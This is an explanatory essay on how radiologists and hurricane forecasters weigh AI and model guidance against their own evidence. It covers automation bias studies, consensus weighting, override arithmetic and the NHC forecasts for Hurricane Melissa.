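In some ways the experiment was close to ordinary work. Many radiologists read scans remotely, and the participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. About 60% of the participants had used AI tools before. Some were offered a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results.

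However, the participants had little chance to learn how to use this model. They saw 50 examples and passed a short test before starting, which is much less practice than months of daily use. Radiologists who regularly learned the outcome of their cases might discover when the model repeats their own evidence. But radiologists get this feedback slowly and incompletely, so experience alone may not be enough.

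CheXpert dates from 2019 and had no access to the clinical history. A more accurate model would strengthen the case for letting AI decide alone. If the model could also read the patient's notes, radiologists would have less evidence of their own to add, and their errors would probably overlap more with the model's.

The finding that AI help does not improve accuracy clearly has exceptions. In the trial with GPT-4 and written cases, physicians scored higher with the AI than without it. Radiologists in the MASAI and PRAIM screening studies also found more cancers with AI, although neither study isolates how much its help contributed.

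How the software presents its output may explain part of the difference. Participants in the chest X-ray experiment saw a probability for every finding, including the uncertain ones that made them less accurate. PRAIM's software marked only mammograms it rated clearly normal or highly suspicious. A hospital could hide other models' uncertain predictions in the same way and test whether this prevents the loss of accuracy that Agarwal and colleagues found.

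So the size of the effect in the experiment doesn't reliably predict the effect a different model would have in a hospital. The two mistakes are more likely to recur with other models, because other experiments have found that people give too little weight to new information and overlook the overlap between sources.

### Why experience did not predict who benefited

Yu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from the same experiment to check whether AI helps the least experienced radiologists most. They found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained from using it, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

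The averaging formula suggests a reason. Suppose two forecasters each have a typical error of 60 miles, and each averages their forecast with that of a model whose typical error is 50 miles, giving their own a weight of 41%. If the first forecaster's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the model's and the second's have a correlation of 0.8, their combined forecasts will have typical errors of 47 and 51 miles. The first gains more because that forecaster's mistakes differ more from the model's. Radiologists also vary in how much weight they give the AI. Years of experience may be a poor guide to both that weight and how closely a radiologist's errors match the AI's.

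Chance also makes the differences between radiologists hard to measure. In the experiment, 48% of radiologists did better with AI, but about half would appear to improve even if AI had no effect on anyone. Radiologists in the largest group gave about 60 assessments with AI and 60 without. With so few, chance could easily shift a person's measured effect by 5 percentage points. To reduce that to 1 point, each radiologist would need to make about 1,600 assessments with AI and as many without. A real link between experience and the effect of AI could therefore exist but be too weak to detect.

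Agarwal and colleagues cite a more promising predictor from Martin (2026), who found that the better radiologists knew their own accuracy, the more they gained from AI. This makes sense, because nobody can give the AI's output the right weight without knowing how often they are wrong themselves. Hospitals could try to improve this self-knowledge by showing radiologists how often their past readings were correct, but nobody has tested whether that would make them better at using AI.

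### Weighting models by past performance

NHC has computers do much of this combining. Its corrected consensus, HCCA, weights the models using a set of past forecasts. NHC introduced HCCA before the 2015 season and chose the models to suit its own needs (Simon and Penny, 2017, *An evaluation of the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)*).

The weights depend on what is being forecast. For storm tracks in 2015, HCCA gave the most weight to the European model and the GFS ensemble average, according to *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)* (Simon, Penny and colleagues, 2018). The weights for intensity varied more. When the researchers tested each model's contribution, the European model helped most with track and two regional hurricane models helped most with intensity.

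A simpler method is to average the models equally. The table compares the approaches for the 2025 Atlantic season, using figures from Cangialosi and colleagues. It includes only cases for which every forecast was available, so the official errors differ slightly from those for the full season.

| Average track error in nautical miles | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official forecast | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
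| Simple consensus (equal weights) | 60.1 | 98.8 | 189.7 |
| HCCA (weights from past performance) | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| Florida State Super Ensemble (weights from past performance) | 58.5 | 95.7 | 229.3 |
| DeepMind's model | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |

Unequal weights worked well for HCCA, which beat the simple consensus at all three lead times. But the Florida State Super Ensemble also learns its weights from past forecasts, and it had the largest error of the five at 120 hours. HCCA's advantage also varied from year to year. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the simple consensus did about as well as HCCA and was slightly better at longer lead times.

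Equal weights often do as well as supposedly optimal ones, a finding economists call the "forecast combination puzzle". This is partly because past data give only a rough idea of the best weights. In the earlier example, the best weight on the forecaster was 8% with a correlation of 0.8, but it would be 21% with a correlation of 0.7 and zero with 0.9. If each of the 13 storms in the 2025 season counted as one independent case, a true correlation of 0.8 could easily appear as 0.7 or 0.9.

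*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) points out that the standard regression method for estimating weights is less efficient when errors persist from one forecast to the next, as they tend to within a storm. Models also change, so a weight learned from last year's version may be wrong for this year's. Equal weights don't require a track record.

### Why different errors are worth averaging

Averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes, because more of their errors cancel. A less accurate model can therefore be the more useful addition. If two models both have a typical error of 50 miles and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them equally reduces the error only to 47 miles. If one is replaced with a model whose typical error is 60 miles but whose errors have a correlation of just 0.3 with the other's, the equal average has an error of 44 miles.

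The main reason to combine AI models with physics-based ones is that their errors can have different causes, which are unlikely to push every forecast in the same direction. A physics-based model may go wrong because its grid is too coarse or its equations simplify a process such as cloud formation. An AI model may go wrong because it was trained on few similar storms.

Their errors are still not independent. According to the National Hurricane Center, DeepMind fine-tuned its model on the starting conditions of the European physics-based model. If those conditions put a storm or the surrounding winds in the wrong place, both forecasts may contain the same error. Several regional hurricane models likewise take their starting conditions from the GFS. Six models that agree on a track therefore provide less evidence than six independent forecasts would. If all six were equally accurate and the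 errors of each pair had a correlation of 0.6, their average would be only as accurate as the average of 1.5 independent models.

### Adding DeepMind's model in 2026

Norcross recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of 2025, neither the National Hurricane Center nor outside experts knew how much weight to give DeepMind's model, which was in its first season.

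After a season of results, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) added DeepMind's model to its simple consensus aids in 2026, including the one for the extent of strong winds. The track aid also includes the European and UK global models, the average of the GFS ensemble and two regional hurricane models. DeepMind's model makes up one-sixth of the track aid when all six members are available, and one-eighth of the intensity aid when all eight are. Three other intensity aids on NHC's June list did not include it, and neither did HCCA.

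A one-sixth weight for DeepMind's model is cautious. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the model's average track error at 48 hours was 41 miles, compared with 60 for the simple consensus. If the two errors had a correlation between 0.5 and 0.8, a one-sixth weight would have reduced the consensus error to roughly 54 to 56 miles. This is a rough estimate because the formula strictly applies to one direction at a time. It suggests that including DeepMind's model would have improved the simple consensus but left it well behind the model alone.

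One good season was not enough to justify a much larger weight, since the leading model often changes. But DeepMind's model kept its lead in track forecasting into September 2026, when Local 10 reported that the model's five-day forecasts had been as much as 30% more accurate than NHC's official ones. If that lasts to the end of the season, NHC will have good reason to give the model more than one-sixth of the weight. HCCA could set a larger weight from the model's record, once that record is long enough to train on.

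The case for giving DeepMind's model more weight is weaker for intensity. In the eastern North Pacific in 2025, its average intensity error at 48 hours was 11.5 knots, the same as the simple consensus's, while HCCA's was 10.6. So far in 2026, HCCA has been the most accurate aid for intensity. When two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are not perfectly correlated, their average is more accurate than either one, so including DeepMind's model should still help.

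### What the expert can add to a consensus

A forecaster who adjusts a consensus can make the same mistake as the radiologists by counting one model's forecast twice. Suppose the forecaster averages NHC's simple track consensus and DeepMind's forecast with equal weight. DeepMind's model is already one-sixth of the consensus, so its total weight is one half plus one-twelfth, or about 58%. The forecaster may have good reasons to give it that much weight, but should do so deliberately.

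Even evidence that seems to be the forecaster's own may already be in the models. Cangialosi and colleagues found that NHC's track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings are in effect, and they credit the additional observations, such as those from aircraft flying through the storm. Forecasters use these observations to judge the storm's structure, but the models also use them to improve their starting conditions. A forecaster who adjusts the guidance for an aircraft report may therefore be counting it twice, unless the report arrived after the latest model run began.

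Software could also combine the two judgments. The radiologist would record a probability before seeing the AI's, and the software would merge them using weights learned from past cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that in their experiment such a combination would have scored 0.88 on the AUC scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The combination would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists. The unaided readings therefore contained useful evidence that the AI lacked, even though radiologists who saw the AI's predictions did not manage to use both those predictions and their own evidence.

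The calculation assumes that radiologists would keep reporting honest probabilities. A radiologist who expects the software to lower 60% to 40% might enter 90% to make sure the patient gets a follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues leave this problem to future research. The software would also need past cases with reliable outcomes, which are scarce in cancer screening. Hospitals could first test the combined result without acting on it, as they would with a new model.

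## Deciding when to override the model

Experts who still disagree with a model after weighing its output against their own evidence can follow it or override it, which means issuing a different result. Doctors have long overridden simpler software. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, told Knowable Magazine that physicians override about half of the warnings in electronic medical records, such as alerts about drug interactions. A doctor can check such a warning quickly because it follows a rule. But an image model usually gives no reasons, so a radiologist who sees nothing where the model has marked an abnormality can't easily tell which of them is wrong.

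A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes:

| | Expert follows the model | Expert overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Correct result | The override creates an error |
| Model is wrong | The error stands | The override repairs the error |

Automation bias is psychologists' term for following a model's incorrect output. Overriding the model more often reduces these errors but creates new ones when it was right.

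### When overriding pays

Suppose a radiologist overrides a model 100 times in a year, correcting 40 errors and introducing 60. Following the model every time would have led to 20 fewer errors. The hospital has to count both outcomes, because the 40 corrections alone would make the radiologist's judgement look good.

The result can change if some errors are worse than others. In the table, a missed cancer has a penalty of 5 points and a false alarm has a penalty of 1.

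| What the radiologist does | 40 errors repaired | 60 errors created | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls women the model cleared | 40 misses (200 points) | 60 false alarms (60 points) | 140 points saved |
| Clears women the model flagged | 40 false alarms (40 points) | 60 misses (300 points) | 260 points lost |
| Some of each | 10 misses, 30 false alarms (80 points) | 5 misses, 55 false alarms (80 points) | No change |

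The same 100 overrides can therefore be very useful or very harmful, depending on their direction. If a miss does k times as much harm as a false alarm, recalling a woman is worthwhile when her chance of cancer is above 1 / (1 + k). If k is 5, this threshold is about 17%. A radiologist should then recall a woman the model cleared if the chance that the model is wrong is above 17%, but clear a woman it flagged only if that chance is above 83%. Breast screening programmes seem to accept a threshold at least this low. The Norwegian programme, for example, found cancer in 15% of the women it recalled.

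Even an expert who is less accurate than the model can improve on it by overriding it in the right cases. Langlotz gives the hypothetical example of an AI tool that finds 95% of the lung nodules (small growths) on chest CT scans, while radiologists find 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, always trusting the tool would miss 50, and always trusting the radiologist would miss 100. If 20 nodules are missed by both, the radiologist would find 30 of the 50 that the tool misses. Accepting everything that either one finds would miss only those 20, but it would also keep the false alarms of both.

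### What happens when the suggestion is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists could recognise bad suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast findings. Every mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

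The last two columns of the table show the override arithmetic for those 40 mammograms, assuming that the radiologists were equally accurate throughout the experiment when the suggestion they saw was correct.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Errors repaired, out of 12 | Errors created, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
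| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Only the very experienced radiologists corrected more errors than they introduced, and the margin was small. The others would have scored better by accepting every suggestion, even though 30% of the suggestions were wrong. A more accurate system would give radiologists fewer errors to correct and more chances to introduce them. Some of the errors they introduced may not matter to patients, though, because neighbouring BI-RADS categories can lead to the same care. The radiologists also did no readings without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have got wrong anyway.

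Dratsch told Inside Precision Medicine that he had expected inexperienced radiologists to be influenced but was surprised that highly experienced ones, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were influenced too. Experience did help when the suggested category was too high: inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias towards these suggestions, and very experienced ones averaged 1.2. A radiologist who has seen thousands of harmless shadows can probably recognise one that a system has rated too suspicious. But choosing a category often involves judgement, so a slightly wrong suggestion can look reasonable even to an expert. Experience is also little help when the radiologist doesn't look at a cancer properly.

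For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial system. The researchers had deliberately included many of the system's mistakes. On the 14 cancers that the system had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also settled on points in these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, but a drop of about 6% probably doesn't explain all the extra misses. Readers may also have seen a cancer and decided it was harmless because the system had not marked it.

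False marks had a different effect. On the 14 healthy mammograms that the system had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a healthy mammogram with three marks, scored from 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the 10 readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, but they had also seen the same images once before.

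The researchers conclude that developers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. But lowering the threshold produces more marks, and more marks take longer to check. The median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

The large fall in sensitivity applies only to cancers the system misses. If it misses 200 out of 1,000 cancers, a fall from 71% to 39% means readers miss 64 more of them. To make up for this, they would have to find 64 more of the 800 cancers the system marks, a gain of 8 percentage points. The higher detection rates in MASAI and PRAIM suggest that AI's help can outweigh this harm. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study, also found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. With AI, they spent more time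 looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. That saves effort when the system marks the right place, but it could make an unmarked cancer easier to miss.

### When the output stays on file

A radiologist may also hesitate to override a model if the disagreement will be on record. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this with 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer. Six radiologists read all of them four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

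In the first session, the six radiologists had no AI. In the other sessions, they saw results that they believed came from AI programs but that one of the researchers had chosen. Twelve of the 90 results were wrong. The researchers told the radiologists either that the AI results would be deleted or that they would stay in the patient's file. In the final session, the results also included a box around any suspicious area. One radiologist suspected the study's real purpose, so the analysis covers only the other five. The table shows how they did on the 12 X-rays with wrong results.

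| Session | Missed cancers when the AI result was wrongly "normal" (4 X-rays) | False alarms when it was wrongly "abnormal" (8 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept on file, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results clearly misled the radiologists, even when they thought nobody would keep the results. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older experiment on computer-aided detection (CAD) with a similar finding. On cancers that CAD had failed to mark, readers without CAD were right 46% of the time, compared with 21% for those who used it.

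The evidence about the file is much weaker. Five radiologists each read four X-rays, which gives only 20 readings per session, so the difference in missed cancers between keeping and deleting the result was about one reading. The difference in false alarms was about two readings out of 40, and only that difference was statistically significant. The participants all came from one site and were co-authors of the paper.

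Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists think agreeing with the AI is legally safer when its result is on record. That is plausible, but nobody in the experiment could be sued, and how jurors view an override is a separate question. The box may have helped radiologists avoid missing cancers by leaving them more attention for the other X-rays. But the session with the box always came last, after they had read the same images three times.

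### Tools that give no reasons

Radiologists in these experiments often followed wrong suggestions, but some radiologists in hospitals disregard the AI's suggestions. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months from January 2019 observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a US teaching hospital, covering more than 1,000 cases. Each department had an AI tool that radiologists consulted after forming their own view. The tools' results differed from the radiologists' views in most cases and always came without explanations.

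The breast radiologists usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them. They each read images from more than 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes per patient, and the tool often marked areas they had already judged harmless. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said.

Radiologists who assessed children's bone age compared an X-ray of the child's hand with textbook pictures at one-year intervals, but their tool gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months. When they disagreed with it, they looked at the same X-ray and textbook again, learned nothing new and rarely changed their minds. Lebovitz and colleagues describe radiologists in both departments as mostly ignoring the tool or accepting its output without much thought.

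The lung radiologists regularly used their tool's output, although it was just as opaque. When the tool marked a spot they had not noticed, they looked for their own reasons to accept or reject it by zooming in, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the CT scan, changing the contrast and checking older scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks this way, rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

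CT scans make such checks easier because they contain far more detail than a single X-ray. The lung radiologists also believed that the tool sometimes found nodules they would miss, so they were willing to spend time checking. The breast radiologists expected little from their tool after years of seeing false marks. This may partly explain why they behaved so differently from Dratsch's participants, who had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Their behaviour is closer to the underweighting of AI output that Agarwal and colleagues measured.

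Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term patient outcomes, so they could not tell whether ignoring the breast tool did any harm. Dismissing its extra marks quickly may have been a sensible use of time if nearly all of them were false, but a radiologist who dismisses every mark will also dismiss the few that are right.

Explanations of a model's result might help experts decide when to override it, but they can also mislead. Software for the bone-age tool could have highlighted the parts of the X-ray that most influenced its result, but the hospital had not installed that feature. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that such highlighting shows where a model found something but not why, and can make a wrong result more convincing. He advises radiologists to treat it as a prompt to look again.

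### When forecasters improved on the guidance

Weather services can check overrides more easily because they can compare both the guidance and the forecaster's version with what happened. *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*, by Mass and Baars, made this comparison for temperature and rain at 29 places in the United States from August 2003 to August 2004. The guidance was Model Output Statistics (MOS), the automated local forecasts that Snellman had worried about in the 1970s. The paper also tested an average of the MOS forecasts from several models.

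The journal version, *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (2005), reports that this average was at least as good as the human forecasts almost everywhere. Forecasters did best against the average on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal for the time of year.

Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, examined a longer record in 2014. The center is the part of the National Weather Service that produces national rain forecasts, among others. The researchers scored forecasts of at least an inch of rain in 24 hours with a measure that ignores the many places where everyone correctly expected less:

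threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

If a forecast correctly predicts heavy rain in 25 areas, misses it in 40 and wrongly predicts it in 35, its threat score is 25 / 100, or 0.25. The GFS, a US model, reached that score for first-day forecasts in 2012, up from 0.14 in 1993. Over those two decades, forecasters scored 20–40% higher than the GFS and another US model. From 2008 to 2012, they scored 5–15% higher than the European model. At its long-term rate of improvement, the GFS would have needed about 13 more years to match the forecasters of 2012.

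A computer-generated ensemble that combined the models and corrected their known biases was ready an hour before the official forecast. In 2012 its scores were statistically indistinguishable from the forecasters', even for three inches of rain, the kind of extreme event where forecasters might expect to improve most on the models.

For temperatures three to seven days ahead, forecasters generally improved the MOS forecast substantially when they changed it by at least 8°F (4.4°C). One likely reason is that they made such large changes only when they had strong evidence that it was wrong. But they did not beat the best corrected ensemble on temperature. A forecaster who improves on one model may therefore be making corrections that a better combination of models could make automatically.

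Both studies predate today's AI weather models and more accurate consensus aids, so current forecasters probably have fewer errors left to repair.

### Good reasons to override

One good reason to override a model is evidence that it did not have. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told The Straits Times that an algorithm can show the probability of a storm's track but "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out the storm's current structure. He was speaking from experience rather than from a measured test, and his point applies best to data that arrive after the model run began.

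Studies give this reason some support. Patients' clinical histories, which the model lacked, slightly improved radiologists' accuracy in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Human forecasters' first-day advantage on temperature also fits, because fresh observations help most with the near future. The rain results are less clear. Forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center finished about five hours after the GFS run arrived, so they could use newer observations, but for an inch of rain, their advantage over the GFS was about as large on the third day as on the first. Newer observations can't explain most of the third-day advantage, because forecasters relied almost entirely on blending models for forecasts beyond 36 hours.

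A breast radiologist might also have older images that the model did not see. If a shadow the model marked has looked the same for years, it is more likely to be harmless. The radiologist still needs to check that it hasn't changed, because some early cancers grow slowly.

Another reason is a known type of failure. Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies gives the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved in the scanner. That is a reason to look more closely at those scans, but overriding the tool on all of them would fix 30 errors and create 70 for every 100 scans. The direction of the error also matters. If 30% of the tool's "normal" results on those scans were missed disease, and a miss did five times as much harm as a false alarm, ordering another test after every such result would be worthwhile.

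The best evidence for overriding a model where it is known to fail comes from weather forecasting, where human changes helped most when the changes were large or the temperatures were unusual. But once forecasters can describe an error precisely, a computer can often correct it, as with the European centre's AI model, which forecasts wind speeds that are too low. Human judgement is more useful for failures that are too rare or too complicated to correct automatically.

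Hospitals can discover local failures by recording when radiologists and the model disagree. Pesapane recommends writing one line whenever the radiologist overrules the model or the model changes the radiologist's mind. The record will be more useful if it includes the reason and, later, the patient's outcome, so that the hospital can check who was right.

Another warning sign is a jump in a model's output between runs. Brown says individual models can "wildly flip their tracks or intensity projections from cycle to cycle". If two successive runs put a storm 120 miles apart at the same future time, at least one must be wrong by 60 miles or more. But Brown also says AI models seem good at quickly predicting shifts in the winds that steer a storm, so a jump could be an early sign of a real change.

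Brown does not give figures on whether forecasters improve their results by overriding a model after a jump. The evidence for averaging models is much stronger, so giving the jumping model less weight is usually safer than replacing the guidance with a personal guess. A mammography model usually gives the same result each time it processes the same image, so a radiologist doesn't get this kind of warning.

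The lack of an explanation is a weaker reason to override, because a model can be right without one. An obvious mistake on an earlier case is also a weaker reason. Kottler says that one "silly" false alarm can lead people to dismiss an otherwise reliable system. A radiologist who disagrees with a model but has no specific reason to think it wrong can look again or ask a colleague. This is particularly important before clearing a woman the model has flagged as highly suspicious, a decision that the EDITH trial leaves to arbitration.

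## Stating confidence and choosing when to issue

Experts who have settled on a result still have to decide how confidently to state it and when to issue it. A hurricane forecaster who waits six hours will have newer aircraft data and fresh model runs, but people on the coast will have six hours less to prepare. A radiologist with a list of unread scans has to decide instead which to read first, because reading one patient's scan makes the others wait.

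### When a warning is worth its cost

The cost-loss rule is a simple way to decide whether to act on an uncertain forecast. Suppose that closing a port and securing its cranes costs $40 million, and that doing so prevents $100 million of damage if a hurricane strikes. Acting always costs $40 million. Doing nothing costs, on average, the probability of a strike times $100 million. Acting is therefore cheaper when

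probability of the event > cost of acting / loss avoided

For this port the threshold is 40%. The loss avoided includes only damage that the action would prevent. If the hurricane would wreck $500 million of warehouses either way, that loss does not affect the decision.

This is the same rule as the recall threshold of 1 / (1 + k) for mammograms. A false alarm costs the port $40 million and a miss costs it an extra $60 million, so k is 1.5 and the threshold is again 40%.

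Thresholds differ widely between users. A family that can board up its windows for $200 and avoid $10,000 of damage should act once the chance of that damage reaches 2%. A hospital that would have to move very sick patients should wait for a much higher probability. No single yes-or-no warning suits both, so there is good reason to publish probabilities as well. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Advisory Archive* (2025) lists wind speed probabilities alongside each of the storm's 41 numbered advisories.

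A more accurate model can push the probability over the threshold sooner. Suppose the port suffers damage if the storm's centre passes within 50 miles, and that two models both forecast a track straight over it. The older model's typical error grows by 40 miles for each day of lead time, and the newer model's errors are a third smaller. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the probabilities of a strike are:

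| Days before the storm arrives | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 29% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 32% | 47% |
| 2 | 47% | 65% |
| 1 | 79% | 94% |

The port should act two days ahead with the older model and three days ahead with the newer one. Both models forecast the storm in the same place, so the extra day comes entirely from the newer model's smaller errors. Using the newer model also avoids alarms in other places. For a port 150 miles along the coast from the forecast track, the probability three days ahead falls from 15% to 10%.

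This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If the older model's ensemble had too little spread, it might show 47% three days ahead when the true figure was 32%. The port would act a day earlier, but too often it would act unnecessarily.

The rule also assumes the port must act now or never. Suppose the probability is 45% today, and tomorrow's forecast will put it at either 90% or 10%. Closing today costs $40 million. If closing tomorrow would still prevent $90 million of damage, waiting costs about $27 million on average, because the port will often not need to close. If closing tomorrow would prevent only $50 million, waiting costs about $43 million on average, and the port should close today. A forecaster deciding when to issue a warning faces the same trade-off on behalf of many people.

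### Hurricane Melissa, advisory by advisory

Melissa was not yet a hurricane three days before it came ashore near New Hope in southwestern Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 185 mph (160 knots). It killed 45 people in Jamaica and did damage equal to about 41% of the country's annual economic output, according to *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026), The Watchers' summary of NHC's final report on the storm.

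NHC forecasters explain each official forecast in a public discussion, so readers can follow how they used DeepMind's model. Philippe Papin wrote all six discussions in the table. The third column gives the highest wind speed in each official forecast. Category 5, the top of the scale, starts at 137 knots. NHC forecasts wind speed in steps of five knots, so its strongest Category 4 forecast is 135 knots and its weakest Category 5 forecast is 140.

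| Issued (UTC) | Hours before landfall | Peak wind forecast (current wind) | How the intensity forecast compared with the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October, 1500 | 146 | 105 knots (45) | Below HCCA and the regional hurricane models |
| 22 October, 2100 | 140 | 115 knots (45) | Closest to HCCA |
| 23 October, 2100 | 116 | 125 knots (40) | Closest to DeepMind's average |
| 24 October, 2100 | 92 | 135 knots (55) | Closest to DeepMind's average |
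| 25 October, 1500 | 74 | 135 knots (60) | Closest to DeepMind's average |
| 25 October, 2100 | 68 | 140 knots (80) | With the stronger aids, including DeepMind's and one regional model |

In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 5* (2025), issued on the morning of 22 October, Papin noted that the average of DeepMind's 50 runs turned northeast and that many of the runs hit Hispaniola (Haiti and the Dominican Republic). Most other models kept the storm moving slowly north-northwest. He kept his forecast track close to theirs but shifted it slightly east "out of respect of the reliable GDMI aid" (GDMI is the center's code for DeepMind's average). He also raised the intensity forecast, though not as far as the model guidance, and warned that further increases might follow.

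One came six hours later, in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 6* (2025). The official forecast had winds rising from 70 knots on the third day to 100 on the fourth, which just meets the definition of rapid intensification. NHC had never before explicitly forecast rapid intensification three to four days ahead, according to figures from the meteorologist Tomer Burg that Lowry cites in *Melissa Forecast to Rapidly Strengthen into a Major Hurricane this Weekend*. Papin was much less sure of the storm's path and described the track forecast as "low confidence".

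By the afternoon of 23 October, Melissa was weaker and poorly organised. DeepMind's average track had suddenly moved from the northeastern side of the guidance to the southwestern side, while two regional models had shifted the other way. Papin wrote in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025) that these shifts showed how uncertain the track was, and he moved the official track only slightly south. He was bolder about intensity, forecasting a rise from 60 to 115 knots in a day and a half. All 50 of DeepMind's runs produced a major hurricane (Category 3 or above).

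A day later the storm's structure had improved dramatically, and *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 14* (2025) called Category 5 "a distinct possibility". Most of DeepMind's runs already forecast that strength.

By the morning of 25 October about 40 of the 50 runs did, but Papin kept the official peak forecast at 135 knots. He wrote in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty". If Melissa drifted into Jamaica early, the mountains would weaken it before it could reach full strength. The leading physics-based models forecast that it would edge towards the island. The AI models forecast that it would move west or slightly south of west over the next day or so, which would keep it over warm water. Papin gave some weight to the AI models because they had forecast tracks best that season. Twelve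 hours later, the storm was moving just south of due west, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 19* (2025).

The National Hurricane Center issued the Category 5 forecast that afternoon in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025). The share of DeepMind's runs that reached Category 5 was still about four-fifths, but the other evidence had changed. An eye was forming on satellite and radar images, and satellite estimates put the winds at up to 90 knots. The GFS, which for days had predicted a track too far east, now agreed with the other models on a direct hit on Jamaica. The latest run of a regional physics-based model also peaked at Category 5.

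So Papin waited for other evidence to support a probability that DeepMind's model had been giving for some time. That was reasonable for a model in its first season, but his stated reason was weaker than it looks. Each of the 50 runs follows its own track, so a count of 40 already allows for some uncertainty about the path. His caution makes most sense if he suspected that the runs were too similar.

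The format of the forecast may also have lowered the predicted wind speed. NHC gives one wind speed for each time, so an 80% chance of Category 5 can appear only in the forecast discussion. Averaging many runs also tends to understate the peak. If one run peaks at 150 knots in the morning and another at 150 in the evening, and each is at 120 when the other peaks, their average never exceeds 135. An official forecast could therefore match DeepMind's average and still have a lower peak than most of its runs.

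Melissa's strengthening paused on 26 October and then resumed, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 22* (2025). Its winds eventually peaked at 190 mph (165 knots), so even the highest of the six forecasts was 25 knots too low.

### How much notice Jamaica had

Accounts of Hurricane Melissa give lead times from nearly three days to five days, and some describe different forecasts. Counting back from the time of landfall clears up most of the confusion. The National Hurricane Center's final report puts landfall at 1725 UTC on 28 October. The center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025), which announced the landfall, is timed at 1700, but the difference is too small to matter.

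In the slides *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, NHC hurricane specialist Reinhart separates three claims. On 23 October, 116 hours before landfall, NHC forecast that a 40-knot storm would become a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica. Four days before landfall, it forecast a major hurricane crossing western Jamaica, and the position was wrong by only 11 nautical miles. Sixty-eight hours before landfall, it forecast Category 5.

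NHC describes the last of these as notice of a Category 5 landfall, which slightly overstates the forecast. On 25 October, NHC forecast that Melissa would reach 140 knots about a day before landfall, then weaken to 130 knots just south of Jamaica and 115 knots after crossing the island. In the text, it forecast "at least" a Category 4 or 5 storm over Jamaica. So NHC gave 68 hours' notice that Melissa would become a Category 5 hurricane and still be extremely strong at landfall, but the winds it forecast for landfall were 30 to 45 knots too low.

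Google DeepMind (2026) says that its model predicted the rapid intensification and the landfall in Jamaica five days ahead "with high confidence". The discussions support this for the intensification, since all 50 runs produced a major hurricane on 23 October. They support it less for the landfall, because the model's average track had only just shifted from the other side of the guidance. Six days before landfall, the average track was turning northeast and many of the runs were hitting the wrong island, although Michigan Public (2025) reported that models' forecasts differed a week before landfall and that DeepMind's got the path and intensity right.

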